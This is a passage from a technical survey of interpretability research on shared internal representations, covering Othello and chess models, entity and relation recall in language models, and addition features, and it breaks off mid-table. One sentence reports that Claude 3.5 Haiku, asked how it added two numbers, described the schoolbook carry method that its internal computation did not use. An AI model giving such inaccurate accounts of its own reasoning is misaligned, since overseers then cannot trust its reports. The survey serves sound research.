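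It is less clear that single neurons compute the captures. If each neuron applies one rule for capturing discs, the model should still update captured discs correctly when an experimenter keeps only the neurons whose rules apply to the current move. In one such test, the model updated them no more accurately than when all the neurons in a layer were set to their average values, except in the later layers, where the test left many neurons in place. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow local rules. The dispute is about how the model computes the board, and later neurons could share the result under either account.

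Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used transcoders and sparse autoencoders on a model of 6 × 6 Othello. Shallow decision trees described many features in the first layer almost perfectly, but few in the last. In layer 4, nine transcoder features responded to an opponent's disc on one particular square. When these were switched off, the probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. Switching off an unrelated feature had no effect. But the combined probability of two moves that should have become illegal fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so the edit removed only part of the information. Similar edits in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. Zhang suggests that later layers may recover the information or that other features may already hold it. All these edits were made in one game, so they are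 better evidence about individual features than about how the model usually works.

### Routes around the board

If every legal move depended on the board encoding, the model should finish computing the board before it computes the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by applying their probes and the model's final output matrix at every layer. They recorded the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were correct and the earliest layer at which all the legal moves were correct. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when the team required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares needed to make each move legal.

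Near the end of the game, few squares are empty and a large share of them are legal moves. A model can then do well by combining emptiness with simpler clues, such as whether a square is on the edge, but these clues don't replace its internal board. Editing discs on that board in 1,000 positions after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The model may get early answers from simple clues and refine them later with the board.

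Hazineh and colleagues got weaker results late in the game. They edited the board at only one layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues edited every layer. This difference may matter because, in Li and colleagues' examples, the next layer restored a disc's original state after they changed it at one layer, and the edit lasted only when they repeated it. Attention heads can still read the earlier moves, so later layers may compute the disc's owner again.

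Repeated edits can't show whether the model keeps one encoding or several, because they overwrite these restored values too. Nanda and colleagues also found a separate encoding of which discs the latest move had captured. Subtracting the direction for one captured disc cut the average error from 1.686 to 0.486. The model may use this encoding to update its representation of the board, or later components may read the encoding directly alongside that representation.

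In Hazineh and colleagues' tests, edits in the last two layers had almost no effect, although probes there were more than 99% accurate. Too little computation probably remains at that depth to turn an edited board into new moves. The same problem affects their test of a one-layer model, which chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A probe could recover most of the board from this model, but edits didn't change its moves as they should. Only a linear readout follows the single layer, and a linear readout can't compute whether several squares form a line. The failed edits show that this model doesn't use the board at that point, but edits there had little chance of working.

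The model also makes more mistakes as the game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. Nanda and colleagues' probes also become less accurate late in the game. Researchers could check whether these natural errors occur together. If the model represents the wrong owner for D5, its predictions for all the moves that depend on D5 should be wrong together, except any it computes by a simpler route.

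### Chess models and the effect of training data

Othello-GPT was trained on random games, which may have made a general representation of the board unusually useful. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 112,000 championship games. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and their best probe of it misclassified 9.4% of squares. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board.

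Training on human games doesn't always have this result. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained on real chess games. Linear probes recovered the board, and edits along the probes' directions succeeded.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer chess model on Lichess games. They found that the residual stream encodes a position in the same way regardless of the order of moves that led to it. This is evidence about the variable's inputs, since many move histories set it to the same value. Measured by the probability of legal moves, their edits succeeded 88% of the time with linear probes and 41% with sparse autoencoders. A failed edit with sparse features is therefore weak evidence against a shared board representation.

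Chess would also allow a stricter test of fan-out. An Othello disc affects every move in much the same way, by being captured or by closing a line of captured discs. A chess piece can block a rook, protect a pawn or give check, so what occupies a square matters to the rules in more varied ways.

### Which parts of the test are complete

| Part of the test | State of the evidence on Othello | Verdict |
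|---|---|---|
| Decode the board | Complete | The activations contain almost the whole board |
| Edit one square and check the set of legal moves | Complete, including unreachable boards | The model uses the encoding |
| Record the effect on each move separately | Only examples | Most moves respond, but a few might not |
| Find an encoding with one move and test it on others | Not reported in these studies | Local features that always agree remain possible |
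| Find readers and switch them off | Partly complete | Many neurons detect particular lines, but other mechanisms contribute |
| Patch the path from one square to one reader | Not reported in these studies | Direct and indirect readers are hard to tell apart |
| Look for copies and other routes | Partly complete | Late in the game there is more than one route |

The results favour the view that many later neurons use a shared representation of the board, rather than a set of unrelated rules for each move. Edits to this representation work even for boards that never occur in play, a vector built only from the board is enough to produce mostly legal moves, and the neurons' rules involve the squares that matter in the game. There is much weaker evidence that the model represents each square in only one place or always uses that representation.

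The most useful missing experiment would measure a transfer matrix for a single square. For D4, the matrix would have one row and one column for each of the 24 moves that the square can affect. The experimenter would learn a direction from one move at a time, edit along it at one layer, and measure the logits of the other 23 moves in positions where D4 matters to them. Fine-tuning an Othello model to give a new kind of output would extend the test beyond legal moves.

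## Worked case: entities in language models and the relations read from them

Facts about a city are more loosely connected than the squares and legal moves of a board game. Paris is in France, its people speak French and the Eiffel Tower stands there, and a language model has to learn most such facts separately. When the model reads "Paris", it might form a single representation of which city it is, which later components use to look up the country, language or landmark. Or it might look up many facts in advance and store them as a set of attributes, with each later component selecting the one it needs.

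### Identity or bundle

In both models, many computations would read from one vector at the token "Paris". Replacing the whole vector with the one for Tokyo would change every answer in either model, so to tell the models apart, the experimenter has to edit part of the vector instead.

Two hypothetical networks represent Paris in different ways. In the bundle network, the vector for Paris is the sum of three directions, one each for France, French and the Eiffel Tower. In the identity network, the vector is an arbitrary code for Paris. Its country reader has one neuron for each city. Each neuron fires when the vector is close to its city's code, and outputs that city's country. The language and landmark readers work the same way.

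| Edit to the vector for Paris | Bundle network | Identity network |
|---|---|---|
| Insert Tokyo's whole vector | Japan, Japanese, Tokyo Tower | Japan, Japanese, Tokyo Tower |
| Insert just enough of Tokyo's vector to change the country | Japan, French, Eiffel Tower | Japan, Japanese, Tokyo Tower |

In the identity network, the country changes only when the vector becomes closer to Tokyo's code than to Paris's, and the other readers then switch too. Its transfer matrix is therefore all ones, while the bundle network's matrix has ones only on the diagonal. Although the bundle is a single vector with three readers, it consists of three local features stored in the same place.

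The contrast between an identity and a bundle depends on how the readers work. Suppose the country reader multiplies the vector by a matrix. Only the part of the vector that this matrix picks out can affect the answer, so that part already works as a country attribute, even if the vector began as an arbitrary code. An experimenter can change that part without affecting the other readers, unless they use it too. Testing whether the readers are linear is therefore one way to distinguish an identity from a bundle.

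### From a name to an answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and the correct completion, "Apple", is the attribute. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, and described three steps.

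The first is enrichment, in which early layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. To measure this, the team applied the model's output matrix to that vector, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated what share of them appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In GPT-2 XL the share was about 4% for the average of the name's input embeddings and close to 50% in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Setting the outputs of ten early MLPs to zero at that position cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%. When the name comes before the relation, this enrichment can't depend on which relation follows.

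Next, the relation reaches the final token. The team blocked the final token's attention to other tokens across several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the tokens outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, and blocking attention to the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered at earlier layers than the subject, so the final token receives the relation before the attribute.

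Attention heads mostly carry out the last step, extraction. In GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer at the final token had the model's answer as its highest-scoring token for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. When the team blocked attention to the subject, the figure for attention layers fell to 30.2%.

Enrichment suggests a bundle, but two other results suggest that the readers also supply some of the facts. When an attention layer extracted an attribute, that attribute ranked only about 1,000th, on average, among the 50,000 tokens scored from the subject's vector. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's weights linked a token of the name directly to the answer. Such a head resembles a reader in the identity network because it stores part of the association. This second test is approximate because it applies the head's weights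 to input embeddings, not to the enriched vectors the head receives.

The roles of MLPs and attention also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs matter most in GPT-style models, but finds that attention matters more than MLPs in Qwen models. A list of readers from one model family may therefore not apply to another.

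### Vectors and neurons that stand for an entity

The best evidence for a single identity comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". In Qwen2.5-7B, the best neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of 200 popular entities.

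Multiplying the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 lowered a normalised score for recalling facts about him from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Trump was still 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similar selective effect. The team then replaced the name in each question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated the original entity's neuron. For 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present, the right answer was among the model's top five predictions for the next token 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the team activated another entity's neuron.

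These neurons usually also responded to misspellings, acronyms and names in other languages, so they pass a version of Buckner's test, in which different cues should set the same internal state. But editing the network this early is close to editing the name itself, so the result is weak evidence of a shared identity. The experiment also used only two questions per entity and tuned the strength of each activation. The effects were weaker in the other six models.

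A single vector can represent a name that spans several tokens. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, took the vector at a name's last token and fed it back into the model without the original text, along with a trained input vector that prompted the model to write out the name. The best models reproduced about 65% of names exactly. When the researchers retrained that input vector for random three-token sequences, the success rate was only 9%, so the model doesn't simply record whichever tokens came before. How often a name appeared in the training data mattered more to success than its length.

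With the original text available, the success rate rose to 93%. The model evidently doesn't need to store the whole name in the last token, because attention can also use the earlier ones. This complicates any edit to an entity, because overwriting the vector at the last token leaves the rest of the name in place, and later heads can still read it.

Morand and colleagues also averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a name. The average was better than the last token's vector for reproducing the name but worse for finding related facts, so identity and attributes may be spread differently over the name's tokens. A linear map trained on 50 landmarks predicted the right country for 74% of new ones from the last token's vector alone.

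### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the whole computation from subject to attribute is approximately linear. Let s be the subject's vector at some middle layer and o the final-layer vector from which the model outputs its answer. For each relation r, they proposed

o ≈ βW_r s + b_r.

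The matrix W_r gives the rate at which o changes with s, and b_r is a constant vector. The team computed both from the model itself, averaging over eight examples, and did not train either to give correct answers. The estimated W_r was too small, so they multiplied it by a number β greater than 1.

In GPT-J, they found maps that matched the model's answers for most subjects in 48% of 47 relations, including the sport a person plays. The clearest failure was the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. In most of the worst failures, the answers were names of people or companies. The team suggests these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

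The same vector could therefore work as a bundle for some relations and as an identity for others. A linear reader can get a person's sport from the vector, while getting a company's chief executive seems to need a further lookup. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) disputes part of the negative evidence. Its linear probes, trained on more examples per relation, predicted the answer's output embedding, the vector the model uses to score that token. They found a linear encoding where Hernandez and colleagues had reported none, but a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that encoding.

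Inverting the map gives an edit. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues took o′ from a prompt about Cat Stevens and added

Δs = W_r⁻¹(o′ − o)

to Davis's vector. In practice they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W_r. On a selection of relations, this worked as well as inserting Cat Stevens's entire vector. But their score covers only the relation that supplied the edit. To separate a bundle from an identity, we would also need to know whether the model still gives Davis's own birthplace.

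The 47 maps may not all be separate readers. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested this by applying the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Several of the mismatched pairs gave the right answer more than 70% of the time. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation and with a university degree overlapped, as did maps for the country of a capital city and of a food. The maps seem to extract broad properties, such as "country", whatever kind of thing the subject is.

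This overlap allowed the team to compress all 47 maps, which contain about 788 million numbers, into a model with fewer than a million while improving accuracy. On new subjects in a larger set of 79 relations, however, the compressed maps were right only 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. Even so, counting relations probably overstates how many distinct properties a model reads from an entity. For example, an experimenter who asks for the country of a city, a dish and a landmark may be testing the same reader three times.

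### Answers built up by addition

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied attention heads, mainly in Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They split each head's effect on the output scores by the tokens it came from. For a prompt such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they found several kinds of component that each give partial support to the answer.

Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, whether or not they answer the question. One such head promotes "basketball" even in "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads attend to "country of" and promote many countries, almost regardless of the subject. The invented scores below show how the two kinds of head combine.

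| Source of support | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither head's output alone ranks Italy above all the alternatives, but the sum of their outputs does. Mixed heads do both jobs by attending to both places, and MLPs at the final token also promote many answers of the right kind. Some heads thus fetch attributes regardless of the relation, and adding the outputs together helps select the right one, whereas in a different account the final token uses the relation to fetch only the right attribute.

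A circuit for country questions would include the relation heads, since removing them would weaken the answer, but these heads don't read the entity. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest relation heads, performance didn't fall on average, which suggests that these heads depend little on the subject. They found preliminary signs that the heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The basketball head, by contrast, reads Jordan's vector during country questions but doesn't help answer them. To count the readers that help answer a query, an experimenter has to check that each component responds to an edit of the entity and that its response moves the answer in the right direction.

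The mixed heads are also a problem because some of what they read at the relation tokens already favours the right answer. Earlier layers have moved information about the subject there, and editing the name at a late layer would not change that information.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

*RAVEL* comes closest to making the edit that would distinguish a bundle of attributes from a single identity. Its city data covers 3,552 cities and six attributes: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. In a typical test, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of" while the experimenter inserts the suspected continent feature from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia", but under the same edit the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

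The Cause score is the share of tests in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average. A perfect edit to a bundle would score 100%. An edit that always turned one entity completely into another would score 50%, with a Cause score of 100% and an Iso score of 0%.

In Llama2-7B, the best method was a version of distributed alignment search trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others. It scored 60.1% on entities it had not used to find the features. The version trained only to change the target scored 56.5%, and replacing the whole vector scored 40.5%. The two parts of that last score add up to 81%, so even replacing the whole vector changed the target attribute in at most 81% of tests on average. The edits covered only the last token of the name, so other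 tokens may have preserved some answers.

An average near 60% could mean that the attributes are entangled or that the edits often failed, so the results for pairs of attributes are more useful. The best method could change a city's language without changing its continent, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Four other supervised methods failed on the same pairs.

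The link between country and language may only reflect how strongly the two are correlated in the data. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, so their link more strongly suggests a single encoding of location. However, both answers are numbers in the same range of formats, so the link could also arise because an edit affects a later step that handles either number.

*RAVEL* scores an edit higher when it changes one attribute and leaves the others alone, whereas a test for a shared variable often looks for other attributes to change too. If an edit changes the model's country for Paris to Japan, the shared-variable test expects the continent to change to Asia. If the continent stays "Europe", *RAVEL* counts that as a success, but in a study of fan-out it suggests that the model stores the country and the continent separately. An experimenter can use the same measurements for both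 purposes, provided they distinguish in their predictions between attributes that follow from the edited one and those that don't.

The results also change with depth. Features found in the earliest layers did not work on new entities, as we would expect if each entity still had its own arbitrary code. From layer 8 the method could change the country fairly reliably, but the Iso score was only about 0.5, rising to 0.8 by layer 16. Together with the early neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, this favours an intermediate answer to the original question, in which the model first identifies the entity, then gradually unpacks it into attributes that later components can read separately. The two results come from different models, and nobody has yet followed the whole sequence in one network.

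### Replacing Texas with California

The prompts in the examples so far name the entity, but a two-step question depends on one that the prompt leaves out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

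The team checked the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals in general. The model then named the capital of another state. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features active. When the team suppressed the features that promote capitals in general, the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

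They then took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depends on an internal encoding of the state, because neither California nor Sacramento appears in the prompt. Replacing the Texas features with those of a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger edit, perhaps because those features fit the later computation less well.

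The swap can succeed even though the model also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Suppose the route through Texas adds 6 to the score for Austin and the shortcut adds 2. After the swap, Sacramento receives 6 and Austin still receives 2, so the top answer changes to Sacramento even though Austin keeps a quarter of its original support. An experimenter who wants to detect the shortcut should record the score for Austin as well as the top answer, and avoid edits much stronger than the model's usual activations.

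One successful swap is also little evidence of fan-out, since it tests only the query for the state's capital. To measure fan-out, the experimenter could keep "the state containing Dallas" and ask for its largest city, its postal abbreviation and a neighbouring state. Swapping in the same California features should then change the answers to "Los Angeles", "CA" and, for example, "Nevada". If only the capital changed, the Texas features in the graph would be specific to that question. A swap could also fail because the later layers lack a copy of one of these facts, as in the two-step question about Lyon's currency.

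### A shared encoding whose effect changes sign

A model can also pick up facts from the prompt itself. Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, studied these in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts like "Lina wears red. Niko wears blue. Now Lina wears". Let a be 1 or −1 depending on Lina's colour, b the same for Niko's, and r be 1 if the prompt asks about Lina and −1 if it asks about Niko. This gives eight versions of each prompt. By comparing them, Shu split the activation at a middle layer into a sum of terms, two of which are

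ab·I_AB + abr·I_ABR.

The product ab is 1 when the two people wear the same colour and −1 when they don't. Both terms therefore concern whether the colours match. The first is the same whichever person the prompt asks about, and the second changes sign with the question. The query-independent share is

‖I_AB‖² / (‖I_AB‖² + ‖I_ABR‖²),

which came to 93.6% in GPT-2 Small, 87.3% in Qwen2.5 and 82.2% in Llama-3.2. These are shares of the interaction between the two colours, not of the whole activation. A single direction fitted on one set of names captured 80% to 89% of the query-independent part for new names. The interaction between two colours was also about as strong when the question was about shapes.

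The models therefore encode the relation between the facts in much the same way, whatever the question. To test whether this encoding affects the answer, Shu removed this part of the activation and restored it with a direction learned from other names. In all three models, this brought the preference for the correct person's colour closer to its original value than using the same direction with its sign reversed or a random direction of the same size. The effects were thousandths of a logit or smaller, so the encoding does influence the answer, but only slightly.

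That influence did not always have the same direction. In Qwen2.5, Shu strengthened the encoding by adding the same vector at the same dose in two prompt formats. The preference for the correct answer rose by 0.0030 logits in one format, where the answers were "orange" and "purple". It fell by 0.0022 in the other, where the prompt assigned words to categories and the answers were "red" and "blue". In Llama-3.2 it rose in both formats. The format and the answer words changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them reversed the effect.

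Shu's derivation explains how a reversal is possible. Let v be the shared direction and let κ be the rate at which the model's score for one colour over the other changes along v. This rate can differ between the eight versions of the prompt. If the edit adds v when the colours match and subtracts it when they don't, the preference for the correct person's colour changes at the rate

β = average of (br·κ) − average of (ar·κ).

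If κ is the same in every version, both averages are zero and the edit has no effect on which person's colour the model chooses. If κ is instead 1.2 when br = 1 and 0.8 when br = −1, and doesn't otherwise vary, β is 0.2. Exchanging the two values of κ changes β to −0.2, although v hasn't changed. The later layers determine the sign of the effect by how strongly they respond to v in each situation.

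Averaging effects across prompt formats can hide readers. The two effects in Qwen2.5 average only 0.0004 logits, so an experimenter who pooled the formats might conclude that nothing reads the encoding. Opposing routes can also cancel within a single format. In Llama-3.2, Shu followed a small edit through selected late layers. Routes through attention alone contributed −12.7 thousandths of a logit per unit of edit, routes through both attention and MLPs contributed +6.0, and the total was −7.4. The experimenter should record the size and sign of each reader's effect separately for each query and prompt format, and combine them only after checking for cancellation.

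A shared variable can properly raise one answer and lower another, but both of Shu's formats ask for the colour or category that belongs to one person, and the edit had opposite effects on the correct choice in the two formats. Whether two colours match also doesn't determine which colour Lina wears. The 82% to 94% is good evidence that the encoding stays the same across different questions, but little evidence of how much any answer depends on it. An encoding with many readers can still be a minor input to all of them, so a count of readers needs to be accompanied by the share of each answer that the encoding controls.

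## Worked case: addition features used in many contexts

The board-game and entity cases concern facts that a network could store once and read many times, such as who holds a square or which country a city is in. A network can also reuse a procedure. Addition is a convenient example because a language model needs it for sums, tables, dates and prices, and an experimenter can easily work out the right answers.

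### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate sizes of the two inputs lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a lookup feature (written _6 + _9), which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

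The model has memorised that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. It doesn't carry a 1, because the approximate path supplies the tens digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, including the carried 1.

The lookup step is there for a reason. A feature fires when the total of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose the last digit of the first number contributes p and the last digit of the second contributes q. Then

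[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

If a feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither of those sums ends in 5. So no feature can detect "the sum ends in 5" directly from the two digits. The model needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits can provide.

Earlier experiments by the same team tested the two paths separately. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

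*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a different account, in which models place numbers on a helix and add them much as one adds angles on a clock face. On a circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. Claude's last-digit path also gives 5, so the two accounts may describe the same mechanism in different terms.

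### The same feature in tables and a citation

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the _6 + _9 feature fires in many places in ordinary text where there is no plus sign. One was a table of start and end times for astronomical measurement periods. The previous periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a business table in which costs rise by about $9,000 a row. The entry after $26,880 is $35,820, and the relevant sum is probably 26 + 9 = 35, in thousands.

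The team studied the journal citation "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995" more closely. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph for the year contains five features that also appear in the graphs for simple sums. These five features combine with others for journals that began around 1960 and for journals that began in years ending in 0.

To test the lookup feature's role, the team replaced it with the one for _9 + _9. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the predicted year should change from 1995 to 1998, and it did. Suppressing the original feature also changed the prediction, mostly through the features for the sum, since its direct effect on the output was weak. The citation therefore depends on a feature that the model also uses for plain arithmetic. The evidence from the tables is weaker, because it shows only that the feature is active where adding 6 and 9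 would help predict the next number.

Searching for places where the feature fires is a good way to find varied uses, but it can't show how often the model adds 6 and 9 without the feature. To measure that, an experimenter would have to collect texts that require this sum and check how many activate the feature. The model also has to recognise that a text calls for addition and select the right numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does this in such different texts.

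### One result with two uses

For the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly answers 27. In the attribution graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model to answer "9" and also activate later features that use 9 as a step towards 27. Other features respond to the type of expression and favour using 9 as a step when there is more to calculate. The push towards "9" partly cancels the support for 27, so the total effect of the 4 + 5 features on the answer would understate how much the model uses them.

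This account comes from the graph of a single prompt, which Lindsey and colleagues say suggests a general strategy. A stronger test would be to replace the 4 + 5 features with those for 4 + 4 and check whether the answer changes to 24. The same edit should change the answer to "(4 + 5) * 2" from 18 to 16.

### Reusing a computation or reusing a variable

In programming, a function can run on many inputs, while a variable holds one value for other parts of the program to read. The lookup feature resembles a function because the model uses the same weights for the sum and the citation, which are separate texts with separate numbers, and neither receives a result from the other. In "(4 + 5) * 3", by contrast, two later computations appear to use the same result, 9, which makes it a candidate for a shared variable.

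| | Reuse of a computation | Reuse of a state variable |
|---|---|---|
| What the network shares | The weights that add 6 and 9 | One stored value, such as the year a journal began |
| How to test it | Edit the same feature in several kinds of text | Edit the value in one text and ask several questions |
| Expected result | The same change of rule affects the answer in each text | All the answers change and remain consistent |
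| Explanation it counts against | A separate adding rule for each kind of text | A separate stored answer for each question |

If a network reuses the same computation in many contexts, it has learned something about numbers that isn't tied to one kind of text. This doesn't show that it has a world model, because a pocket calculator also uses the same circuit for every sum without representing what the numbers refer to.

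An experimenter could also use the citation to test for a shared variable, by replacing the features for a journal that began in 1960 with those for one that began in 1950 and then asking about *Polymer* in several ways. If the variable is shared, the model should date volume 36 to 1985 and volume 10 to 1959, and say that the journal began in 1950. If only the volume dates changed, the model would have a separate encoding for answering when the journal began.

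A network can reuse an adding procedure only if the numbers reach it in a form it can read. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that models encode numbers in much the same way in many contexts. Their probe gives each candidate number r the score

Σ_j z_j a_j sin(f_j r + φ_j),

where each z_j is a linear function of the activations, and training sets the size a_j, frequency f_j and shift φ_j of each wave. The team tested it on six models, using text about subjects such as medicine and cooking, and on numbers that were not in the probe's training data. It identified the number more than 90% of the time in most tests, though it was less reliable in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained at one layer usually worked at others, and one trained on ordinary text also worked on mathematical prompts. A probe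 trained on mathematical prompts did not transfer well to ordinary text, so it probably relied partly on patterns specific to those prompts.

The team also moved the activations towards the code for the right answer on problems the models had got wrong. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, with the strength of the edit chosen separately for each case. Later layers can therefore use this code to produce an answer. The experiment doesn't test whether several computations use the same stored number.

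### Narrow rules with wide use

Nikankin and colleagues argue that these models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. They tested this by switching off all the neurons in Llama3-8B that follow one rule, such as those that respond when the first number is even. Accuracy, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still answered most problems correctly because it uses several kinds of rule for each one.

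More neurons had rules that applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain its mistakes. But together, the neurons supported the right answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong. Some neurons fail to fire when their rule applies, and others promote the right number only weakly.

Many of these neurons serve more than one operation. For each of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the team listed the 3,200 most important neurons. The lists for any two operations had an average Jaccard index of 54%, so they shared about 2,200 neurons. Three attention heads, which bring the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, were in the circuits for all four operations.

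In arithmetic too, a heuristic can cover a narrow set of numbers and still be shared across many contexts. The _6 + _9 feature handles one of the 55 unordered pairs of last digits, but it is active in plain sums, tables and citations. If the model had separate features for sums, astronomical tables, cost columns and citations, it would need 220 features instead of 55 to cover every pair.

### The same problems in symbols, code and words

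The examples from Claude show that sharing across formats is possible, and several studies from 2026 measure how common it is. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. They ranked neurons in the later layers for each format and operation, using only problems the model solved. To do this, they shortlisted 2,000 neurons per layer with attribution patching and reranked them with exact patching. They then looked for neurons near the top of the rankings in all three formats.

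The overlap was greatest when the team kept the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and fell as they added less important ones. They then kept only the shared neurons in the later layers and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. In Llama-3-8B, shared neurons drawn from the top 100 to 500 in each layer were almost enough to maintain performance on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The team left the attention heads and earlier layers intact throughout, so the results apply only to the last part of the computation.

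Performance can still differ sharply between formats. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of multiplication problems in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. To find out why, the team took problems the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. When symbols were the failed format, this corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

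Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from different activations in one circuit rather than from separate circuits. The transfer is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because these late neurons already help produce the correct answer in the successful run. Copying their activations may copy that answer, even if the model computed it differently in each format. The original fault could also lie in earlier layers, where the model encodes the problem.

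The shared neurons also don't behave identically in every format. On average, only 30.6% followed exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. This standard is strict, because one neuron can follow several types of rule and all of them have to match. The average is well above the 5% or less expected from shuffled labels, but a neuron may still do partly different work in different formats.

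### Predicting which problems a model will solve

If success in a new format depends on reusing the familiar arithmetic circuit, measuring that reuse should help predict which problems a model gets right. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this on 13 models with 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They paired each problem with a version whose signs were reversed, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and used attribution patching to find the neurons responsible for the difference between the model's answers. The method uses the model's own answers, so it also works when they are wrong.

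For each model, the numeric circuit is the top 1% of neurons on problems written in digits. The team found a circuit for each language in the same way.

| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard index with the numeric circuit | Share of neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
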